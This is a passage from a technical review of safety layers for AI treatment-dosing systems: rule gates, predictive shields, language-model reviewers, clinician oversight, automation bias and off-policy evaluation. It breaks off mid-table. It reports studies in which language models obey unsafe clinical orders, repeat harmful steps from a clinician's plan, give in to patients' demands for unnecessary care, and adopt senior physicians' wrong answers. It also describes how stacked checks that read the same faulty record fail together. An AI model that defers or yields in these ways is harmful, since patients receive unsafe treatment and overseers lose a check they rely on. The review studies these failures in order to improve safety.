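A rule layer can ensure that no recommended dose exceeds a simple limit. Doses that follow the rules are all safe only if the rules cover every serious hazard, the rule layer receives accurate information about the patient's state, blocking a recommendation is itself safe, and doses within the limits remain safe when given one after another.

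Even in the study by Wu and colleagues, it is doubtful that the rules catch enough of the harmful answers. An emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs from the Llama 70B test without knowing which ones the rules had allowed. The physician rated five of the 30 allowed answers as potentially harmful, two of them at catastrophic severity. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. The automatically measured violation rate in the same test was 0.0%. The physician's ratings put the rate of potentially harmful answers among those allowed at 16.7%, which is clearly above zero but is a rough estimate because it comes from one reviewer and 30 answers (95% confidence interval 7% to 34%).

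Rules also fail when they use the same wrong record as the policy. Suppose a patient weighs 60 kg but the record says 120 kg. The policy recommends norepinephrine at 0.2 µg/kg/min, and the pump delivers 24 µg/min, which is 0.4 µg/kg/min for this patient. A gate with a limit of 0.25 µg/kg/min passes the dose because it also uses 120 kg. Similarly, a rule against giving penicillin to allergic patients won't block the drug if the allergy is missing from the list.

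The rules in Wu and colleagues' system depend partly on the model's self-report. For example, one rule forbids a treatment recommendation if the safety card lists missing information. If the model does not detect that information is missing, it leaves that field empty and the recommendation passes. When Wu and colleagues removed key clinical data from all 2,935 scenarios, the violation rate with handoff stayed at 0.0%. This confirms that the rules still worked as designed, but the physician did not review those answers.

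Software can also corrupt the state before any rule applies. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue et al., 2026) describes a wound-care system that replaces missing numbers, including wound area, pain level and the percentage of dead tissue, with 0.0. Its safety rules mostly match words such as "pus" and "necrotic", so the zeros may not affect them. But a rule that reacted to a high percentage of dead tissue would treat an unexamined wound as having none.

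Blocking a recommendation is safe only if what happens instead is safe. If a check blocks the vasopressor norepinephrine because a laboratory value is out of date, the delay can be fatal for a patient whose blood pressure is 50 mmHg. In someone with type 1 diabetes, stopping insulin protects against low glucose for a while, but several hours without it can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

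The physician's review shows the same problem. The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs harmful, but all 20 lacked critical information because they only advised the user to consult a provider. That advice is harmless if a provider is at the bedside and has time to act. Each block therefore needs its own fallback, such as keeping the vasopressor at its current rate and paging the doctor. Testers should count the harm from delays and mistaken blocks as well as the unsafe doses that get through.

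A series of permitted doses can add up to a dangerous total. A limit of 500 mL of fluid every four hours still allows 9 litres over three days. Insulin doses can accumulate too. A limit on the running total would help, but the rule layer would need a record of every dose, including those that staff or the patient gave outside the system.

### A predictive check on unfamiliar patients

Kwon and colleagues compared fixed rules with a check that looks ahead. Their simulated patients had type 1 diabetes or type 2 diabetes treated in one of two ways, and the study used no language model. They trained policies with eight "safe" reinforcement learning algorithms, which limit the expected penalty for unsafe outcomes during training. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and then tested it on others.

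Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time on the training patients, but 74% to 78% of the time on the new patients. The eighth performed badly on both groups. The other seven all met the study's targets for time in range and glucose risk during training, but none met them on the new patients. A constraint that holds on the training patients can therefore fail when insulin sensitivity or absorption changes.

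The predictive shield forecasts a patient's glucose for each of the policy's most likely actions and penalises those predicted to push glucose too low or too high. In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points with six of the eight algorithms and made almost no difference with the other two. The largest gains, about 14 points, were in patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps.

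A shield with fixed rules often left patients worse off than no shield. It gave large insulin doses to correct high glucose, which pushed glucose too low. The system then recommended extra food, which raised glucose again. The fixed rules did better than a predictive shield only when the underlying policy was very poor, because the predictive shield mostly adjusts the policy's own choices.

The predictive shield also has gaps. Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends carbohydrates and stops all insulin. From 60 up to 80 mg/dL, a range that includes the clinical threshold of 70, Kwon and colleagues turn the forecasts off because small errors there caused repeated unnecessary corrections. The patient depends on the policy alone in that range.

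Kwon and colleagues also prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above $70+\varepsilon$, then glucose will stay at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress can invalidate the forecast on which the proof depends. The proof also covers only permitted actions, whereas the shield makes the others less likely without ruling them out.

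### Residual risk when checks share an input

Residual risk is the rate of unsafe recommendations that remains after the checks have acted:

$$\text{residual risk}=\text{unsafe rate}\times\text{share missed}$$

If 4% of recommendations are unsafe and a check misses 20% of those, the residual risk is 0.8% of all recommendations. The same multiplication applies when the check is a person. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators judged 7.8% of a model's responses in African primary care potentially harmful, and clinicians at least partly followed 58% of those, so about 4.5% of all responses were both potentially harmful and at least partly followed.

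The unsafe rate must include hazards that the rules do not recognise. For Llama 70B, the rules allowed 98% of the answers. In a sample of allowed answers, the physician rated one in six potentially harmful. If that sample is representative, about 16% of all answers were potentially harmful and passed the rules.

A second check reduces the risk less when both checks rely on the same wrong data. If each check misses 20% of unsafe recommendations and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. But suppose that 60 of 400 unsafe recommendations are unsafe because the patient's weight is wrong in the record. Two checks that both read the record miss all 60. If each also independently misses 20 of the other 340, its own miss rate is still 20%, but both checks miss about 61 of the 400, or 15%.

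| Number of checks | Unsafe recommendations missed, if independent | Missed, if all read the same record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 61 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 |

With two checks, the residual risk is 0.61%, nearly four times the 0.16% expected if the checks failed independently. Adding a third check blocks hardly any more unsafe recommendations. If the second check took the weight from a bed scale, and missed those 60 cases no more often than the other cases, only about five unsafe recommendations would get through.

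Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because the miss rate is 20% in both columns. Testers need to count how often the checks miss the same case.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the missed neurological condition in the study by Wu and colleagues. But it may share the policy's inputs and may defer to the recommendation it is supposed to check.

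Kim and colleagues arrange language model reviewers in up to three tiers, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each reviewer returns a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a vote on whether to escalate. One vote is enough to propose escalation, but the next tier can refuse it and send the case back. A final model combines the opinions into a risk assessment, which blocks a treatment only if developers connect it to a veto.

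Kim and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on five safety benchmarks. Its clearest lead was in medical triage, where it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1% for the next-best method. On three other benchmarks it led by 0.7 to 4.0 points, which is close to or within the reported variation. On the fifth, it had the highest harmfulness score of all the methods. They count this as the best result, although they describe lower scores as safer. None of the benchmarks required the reviewers to judge a dose recommended by a treatment policy.

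Removing the first tier did the most damage, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. In another test, some reviewers had instructions to favour low-risk ratings and resist escalation. Safety fell as more reviewers had these instructions, though less than in two competing systems. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

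Adding reviewers does not help if they all rely on the same false record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that language models could repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care, so a reviewer that reads the same note as the first model could make the same mistake.

A proposed plan can also influence a reviewer directly. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, researchers showed 21 model variants a plan from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis and told them to do their own analysis. On average, the models repeated 41.0% of the plan's severely harmful steps and 32.1% of those that could cause death. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs cut these figures to 9.7% and 5.3%. This filter removes many occasional errors, but not the ones a model makes consistently.

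*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), a Mount Sinai study, is the largest test of whether models obey unsafe clinical requests. It tested 20 models on requests such as skipping the required steps after a critical brain scan or not arranging follow-up blood tests. The models chose among two harmful and two safe responses. Some prompts added pressure, such as an order from a senior doctor, and some included a short reminder to verify or escalate unsafe requests. Market Business News reports that the peer-reviewed version, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, covers 601 cases, repeated to produce more than 10 million outputs.

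| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Based on real discharge advice | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Most of the harmful choices would have occurred without any pressure. According to counts in the supplement to *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* (Omar), models without the reminder made harmful choices on the synthetic cases 9.6% of the time under neutral wording and 11.5% under a direct order. Removing commanding language from a policy's recommendation would therefore probably not be enough to make a model review it critically.

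The harmful choices vary widely in severity, and one is leaving out advice to take a laxative. The models also acted as hospital staff carrying out a request rather than as reviewers of a dose, so a reviewer in a hybrid might do better or worse. Still, a reminder to put safety first is clearly no substitute for a veto. The type of response also changed within about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, so a reviewer might stop a dose once and approve it the next time.

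Developers also cannot assume that the most capable model will best resist pressure from patients. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 20 models for unnecessary care, including scans and opioids. The rate at which each model gave in ranged from 0% to 100%, and general capability was a poor predictor of which models would resist.

Evidence from practice mostly concerns the alerts that models raise. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts rated 91.8% of 1,000 outputs behind a model's red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. That figure excludes cases in which the model should have raised an alert but did not. *ClinAuth*, a benchmark for medical language models, targets this failure, in which a model fails to object to a harmful decision. Until testers have measured such misses on the doses a policy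 actually recommends, a reviewing model's objection can be a reason to call a clinician, but its approval should not override a fixed rule.

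## The clinician's power to refuse a recommendation

A clinician may still be able to refuse a recommendation that has passed every automatic check. How much protection this gives depends on when the clinician can step in, what they know about the patient, and how people respond to a machine's advice.

### Approval, interruption and later review

Human oversight takes three main forms, which differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

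| Form | What the clinician does | If nobody responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts, changes or refuses each dose in advance | The patient does not receive the dose | Fluid and vasopressor advice every four hours |
| Interruption | Supervises the system and stops it if something looks wrong | The dose goes ahead | An insulin pump that adjusts its own rate |
| Later review | Examines past doses and outcomes | The same error can continue | A monthly audit of vasopressor use |

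Requiring a clinician to approve each recommendation gives the most control but takes the most time. The insulin controller by Lops and colleagues sets the pump's rate every three minutes, or 480 times a day, so nobody could approve each change. Waiting for approval can also harm a patient in shock who needs more vasopressor while the doctor is busy elsewhere.

Later review can reveal errors that can't be seen in any single decision, such as those caused by a faulty reward function, but it cannot protect a patient who has already received the dose.

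### The argument that clinicians will catch the errors

When a system only advises and the clinician decides, the clinician can stop an unsafe dose only if they notice that it is wrong, have information that does not come from the system, have time to use it, and are willing to overrule the advice. The usual case for relying on oversight, that unsafe doses will not reach the patient, assumes that all four conditions hold. If each held for 95% of unsafe doses, independently of the others, clinicians would stop only about 81% of them.

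Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it or against one's own evidence. It can undermine the argument even when the clinician has good information and plenty of time.

### Thirty-eight physicians in a simulated intensive care unit

The most direct evidence on sepsis doses comes from Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They set up a ward in a simulation suite at Imperial College London, with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each reviewed six patients with sepsis.

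For each patient, the physician chose hourly rates of fluid and norepinephrine and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). They then saw a recommendation and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically. This last question separates ordinary disagreement from a belief that the dose is dangerous.

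Of the 228 trials, 76 had an unsafe recommendation and 152 a safe one. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe ones, where escalating meant requesting a senior opinion. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, but the 29% excludes escalations.

The 92% also depends on what the senior colleague would have decided, which the experiment did not test. Not every request was a reaction to unsafe advice. Physicians asked for another opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation, in 57% after an unsafe one and in 36% after a safe one.

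Junior physicians asked for another opinion much more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Advice also influenced the physicians' own prescriptions, which changed in 46% of trials. After unsafe advice, the vasopressor dose shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A shift of 0.08 is as large as the entire lowest non-zero dose level in the AI Clinician's grid. A physician can therefore refuse an extreme dose and still prescribe differently because of it. Physicians whose doses shifted most tended to ask for a second opinion.

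The display gave four kinds of explanation:

- how much better the recommended action's estimated value was than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three most influential training examples

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the recommendation screen more when the advice was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations, against 700 when it was safe). They did not look significantly more at the explanations, or return more often to the chart or the monitor. They may have recognised the unsafe doses from the numbers alone.

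The gaze results first appeared in a companion paper by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Physicians fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. Good ratings from clinicians are therefore weak evidence that explanations help them catch errors.

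The 83% is probably higher than a hospital could expect. Festor and colleagues invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme enough that most clinicians would object, which they acknowledge may inflate the result. The physicians faced no time pressure and made only one decision per patient. They also had good reason to be suspicious, because a third of the recommendations were unsafe and they knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. The experiment does not show how often they would catch a recommendation to give moderately too much fluid that resulted from a missed diagnosis of heart failure.

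### Rare errors and frequent refusals

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 2% of them unsafe, and clinicians stop safe and unsafe advice at the rates in the simulation.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe | 284 | 696 | 980 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

The clinicians reduce the share of unsafe doses from 2% of all recommendations to about 0.5% of those they accept, but only about one refusal in 18 concerns an unsafe dose.

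Whether the other 284 refusals leave patients worse off depends on what the clinicians do instead. If their own doses are just as good as the recommended ones, the refusals do no harm. If the policy is better than usual care, the refusals cancel part of its benefit. Some refusals will reflect ordinary disagreement, because physicians in the simulation chose very different doses when given the same information, even before they saw any advice.

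The refusal rates might also change over time. Clinicians who see an unsafe dose once in fifty recommendations, instead of once in three, may become less alert. If they stopped only half of the unsafe doses, 10 of the 20 would get through.

### Noticing wrong advice from a language model

Extreme doses are easier to recognise than a plausible mistake in a well-written answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial that tested the effect of such mistakes on physicians. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

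One group received the model's original advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

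Experience reduces clinicians' tendency to follow wrong recommendations but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The intensive care physicians did far better, but the doses they judged were extreme, and they had seen only one guaranteed safe recommendation beforehand.

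Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on how accurately 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions. They attribute this resilience to expertise. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice.

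### Persuasive rationales

Evidence is mixed on whether fluent reasons make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered each question alone, then saw the model's answer and rated its sources. They were much less likely to resist wrong advice that seemed to have a supporting citation, but this result comes from only 48 decisions.

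The researchers also did not randomise the quality of the sources. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the result does not prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised the form of the advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each, either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

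| Output | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Showing the reasoning did not make wrong diagnoses noticeably more persuasive than giving a bare answer, but showing a ranked list apparently did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

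However, the three kinds of output were wrong on different cases. When the analysis included only cases in which all three were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

The benefit also probably would not carry over to a rationale for a dose recommended by a policy, because the rationale may show no sign of the policy's mistake.

### Information that does not come from the system

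A clinician who examines the patient can notice swelling or laboured breathing that the record omits. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, the physicians had a chart, a monitor and a patient to examine, none of which depended on the recommendation system. In a hybrid system, the clinician may instead read a summary by the same language model that prepared the policy's input, and so miss the same information that the policy lacks.

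Doses from a learned policy are hard to check because no bedside test can confirm that one dose has a higher long-term value than another. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to an effective drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and also judged the drug more effective in them. The physicians' attitudes to AI and views of its reliability made no difference. The label influenced how they interpreted the results as well as how they treated the patients, so the same clinicians might not notice the error when they later review the patients' responses.

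### Time to check and willingness to overrule

The physicians with eye-tracking data in the simulation took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. At that pace, a doctor checking a recommendation for each of 12 patients every four hours would need about six and a half hours a day. Most hospitals could not spare that time, so many checks would probably be shorter.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in pathology. Experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment 38 times, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure left the 7% rate unchanged but made the resulting errors larger. Larger errors matter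 more with drug doses, because a doctor in a hurry might accept a much more dangerous one.

Clinicians must also be willing to act on their doubts. Festor and colleagues tested this by having the nurse make up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, agreed to allow a dose they had intended to stop. Staff might face stronger pressure if their hospital had officially adopted the system or a senior doctor supported its advice.

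Automation bias is not inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with real patients that looked for signs that doctors adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against widespread copying, but the trial did not introduce wrong advice and could have missed a few serious cases.

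### Better decisions on average, and the risk to skills

Advice that misleads some clinicians can still improve clinicians' decisions overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

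*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that AI advice with explanations significantly improved junior clinicians' insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but both groups became more confident. The extra confidence might make senior clinicians less likely to question a wrong dose later.

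The evidence for sepsis is less encouraging. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 228 critical care physicians managed six complex cases on paper, and a panel of sepsis experts rated their decisions. The researchers tried several forms of AI advice, including some that left more of the reasoning to the physician. None produced significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. Good and bad effects may have cancelled out, or the physicians may have largely ignored the advice. Either way, a policy with a high estimated value on past records may not improve the treatment doctors choose.

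These experiments were also too short to show whether clinicians lose skills when they use such systems for years. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review suggesting that reliance on decision support could gradually reduce doctors' opportunities to practise, particularly in diagnostic reasoning. This long-term risk is plausible but has not been measured. It matters for oversight because clinicians who rarely choose a dose themselves may become worse at recognising a bad one. Junior doctors may be most at risk because they can gain the most from advice and have had the least practice without it.

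### Recording one's own plan first

Most trials of remedies for automation bias concern diagnosis, so their results may not apply fully to dosing. A common proposal is that clinicians record their own plan before they see the advice. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, showing physicians a language model's explanation first increased the share who were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct, by 19 percentage points.

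That measure is imperfect because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions and, with an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, many would have got all of those cases wrong without deferring to the AI. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy. Lead author Orson Xu nevertheless argues, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that for less experienced users an explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

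Recording a plan first is not enough, since the intensive care physicians did so in every trial and still failed to stop 17% of the unsafe doses. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most before doctors had formed a hypothesis, so waiting may also make the advice less useful. But a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. With a treatment policy, the software can also compare the recorded plan with the recommendation and call a colleague if the two doses are far apart.

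### Showing disagreement

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning display in 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families.

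The group with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can work, although the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the traffic light. The display may also help less with errors that the language model makes by itself. Other models can often spot a mistake that researchers have inserted, but they may make the same mistakes as the language model, and the light would then be green despite the error.

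### Requiring a second opinion

A second physician can reduce the number of unsafe doses or unnecessary refusals, depending on which decisions they review. The table applies the simulation's rates to the earlier 1,000 recommendations and assumes the two physicians judge independently.

| Arrangement | Unsafe doses stopped, of 20 | Safe doses refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 17 | 284 |
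| A second physician reviews accepted doses and can refuse them | 19 | 486 |
| A second physician reviews refused doses and can reinstate them | 14 | 82 |

Having a second physician review the accepted doses is safer but means refusing about half of the safe advice. If the second physician reviews only the refusals, much of the safe advice is saved, but six unsafe doses get through instead of three. Physicians with similar training would often make the same judgment, so a second opinion would change less than these figures suggest. Hospitals could limit the work by requiring a second opinion only for large doses, or for doses far from the first physician's plan.

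A language model would be a cheaper second reviewer, but the clinician's plan and seniority may both influence it. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), models usually corrected a physician's wrong answer, but they adopted it more often when the physician was senior. For Claude Sonnet 5, the adoption rate rose from 5.6% to 14.9%. The software should therefore withhold the clinician's plan and seniority until the model has recorded its own assessment.

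## Estimating a hybrid system's value from past patient records

Most treatment policies are never tested with clinicians who could accept or refuse their recommendations. Instead, developers use past records to estimate how patients would have fared if the policy had chosen their treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of policies learned from health records and found that 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

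*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines a policy's value as the average total reward that patients would receive under it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this value from the records of patients whose clinicians followed their own, different policy. The records do not show what would have happened under any other treatment, so every method must rely on assumptions about those outcomes.

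### Reweighting past patients

Importance weighting gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the policy would have favoured. For example, if 100 similar patients each needed one decision, and the policy would choose norepinephrine more often than their clinicians did, the patients who received norepinephrine would get more weight.

| | Norepinephrine | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received it | 20 | 80 |
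| Survivors | 16 | 56 |
| Policy's probability of choosing it | 60% | 40% |
| Weight per patient | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 |

In the records, 72% of these patients survived. The survivors' weights sum to $16\times3+56\times0.5=76$ out of a total of 100, so the estimated survival under the policy is 76%.

A hospital stay involves many decisions, so the method multiplies the ratios. Let $\pi$ be the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ the clinicians' policy. The ratio at review $t$ is $\rho_t=\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$, and patient $i$'s weight, $w_i$, is the product of these ratios over the whole stay. If $G_i$ is the patient's discounted return, weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives

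$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This estimate is trustworthy under three assumptions. Clinicians must sometimes have given each kind of patient every treatment the policy might choose for them. The model that researchers fit to estimate $\pi_b$, the clinicians' unrecorded treatment probabilities, must be accurate. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For example, if clinicians gave norepinephrine to patients who looked stronger than their charts suggested, the 76% is too high.

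### How a few patients come to dominate

Multiplying the ratios across reviews makes the weights extremely unequal. Over 12 reviews, or two days, a ratio of 1.5 at each review gives a weight of $1.5^{12}\approx130$, and a ratio of 0.5 gives $0.5^{12}\approx0.0002$. Neither ratio is unusual for a policy whose choices differ moderately from the clinicians' choices.

The *effective sample size* expresses this inequality as a number of equally weighted patients:

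$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one patient has a weight of 130 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is $229^2/(130^2+99)$, or about 3. The 100 patients are then about as informative as three equally weighted ones. If 70% of the other 99 survived, the estimated survival rate would be 87% had the heavily weighted patient lived and 30% had that patient died.

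Researchers often cap the ratios to steady the estimate, but this biases it because the weights no longer match the policy under evaluation. Another remedy, per-decision weighting, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that moment. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the stay, but much less when the only reward is for survival at the end.

### Fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator

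Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids multiplying ratios. It trains a model of the policy's action values by repeated regression on the recorded steps $D$:

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_Q\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in D}\Big[Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')\Big]^2$$

Each round predicts the reward from one step plus the previous round's estimate of the reward that follows under the policy. The policy's value is then the average prediction for patients at the start of their stays.

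FQE also needs a state that includes everything relevant and a model flexible enough to represent the true values. Its errors typically come from extrapolation. For a dose that clinicians almost never gave, the model still returns an estimate, without any indication of how few patients support it.

The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the fitted model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. With $\hat V(s)$ as the model's average value over the policy's choices and $\rho_t$ as the ratio at step $t$ alone,

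$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left[r_t+\gamma\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the value model predicted. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the value model or the ratios are right, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust (DR). If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong even in large samples. The DR estimator also doesn't correct for unrecorded factors that influenced both treatment and outcome.

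*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in the evaluation itself, to predict how a patient's clinical measurements would change under treatments the patient did not receive. It then applies a known reward function to those predictions to produce extra data for the estimator. The method covers single decisions and could help where records are sparse. In a hybrid system, however, it risks a common-cause failure. If the same language model helps choose the dose and predict its effects, an error about vasopressors could make a bad policy look good.

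### Turning advice into probabilities

Importance weights and the DR estimator require $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that the system would have chosen the treatment the patient received. Advice such as "give fluid cautiously and reassess" does not include this probability. A language model assigns a probability to every string of text, but many strings recommend the same dose, and summing all their probabilities is infeasible.

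One workaround is to query the model 20 times and count how often it recommends each dose. A dose with a true probability of 2% will be missing from the 20 answers about two-thirds of the time. When that happens, its estimated probability is zero, and so is the weight of any patient who received it.

Treating the model's single answer as certain is worse, because one disagreement with the clinicians gives the whole stay a weight of zero. If a model agreed with them at half of all reviews, independently each time, it would agree with them throughout a 12-review stay for only about one patient in 4,100.

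*EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis system built on a generative model of patients, uses a softmax to convert its predicted scores for four classes of action into probabilities. This makes evaluation possible, but the resulting estimate is for a policy that chooses actions at random with those probabilities. A bedside version that always took the top-scoring action could have quite a different value. The paper also describes a cap of 10 on the cumulative weights, but its formula caps each ratio separately, so the product over a stay could still become very large.

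### How R-LLMC chooses a dose

R-LLMC, which Pei and colleagues published in November 2026, solves the probability problem by restricting what the language model can write. The model, Qwen3-4B, receives 20 clinical values as labelled text and has learned from past care to predict the clinicians' next treatment as two digits from 0 to 4, one for the vasopressor level and one for fluid. The software sets aside every other possible output and reads off the model's probabilities for the digits:

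$$p(v,f)=p(v)\,p(f\mid v)$$

This gives an exact probability for each of the 25 actions. The rest of the procedure takes four steps:

1. The system draws eight proposals from these probabilities. On average they include 4.6 different actions.
2. A separate numerical critic, trained on whether patients survived, estimates the value of each proposal. The critic has two sets of value estimates and uses the lower one.
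3. The system sets aside proposals on which the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, unless that would exclude all eight.
4. It recommends the remaining proposal with the highest value.

The final choice is random, because it depends on the eight draws, but Pei and colleagues derive its probabilities exactly. They rank all 25 actions, putting those that pass the threshold first and then ordering by value. Let $F(a)$ be the language model's total probability for action $a$ and everything ranked below it, and $F^-(a)$ the total for the actions below it only. Action $a$ wins if none of the eight draws ranks higher and at least one of them is $a$, so

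$$\pi(a)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8$$

An invented case with only three possible actions shows how strongly this shifts the probabilities.

| Critic's ranking | Language model's probability | Final probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
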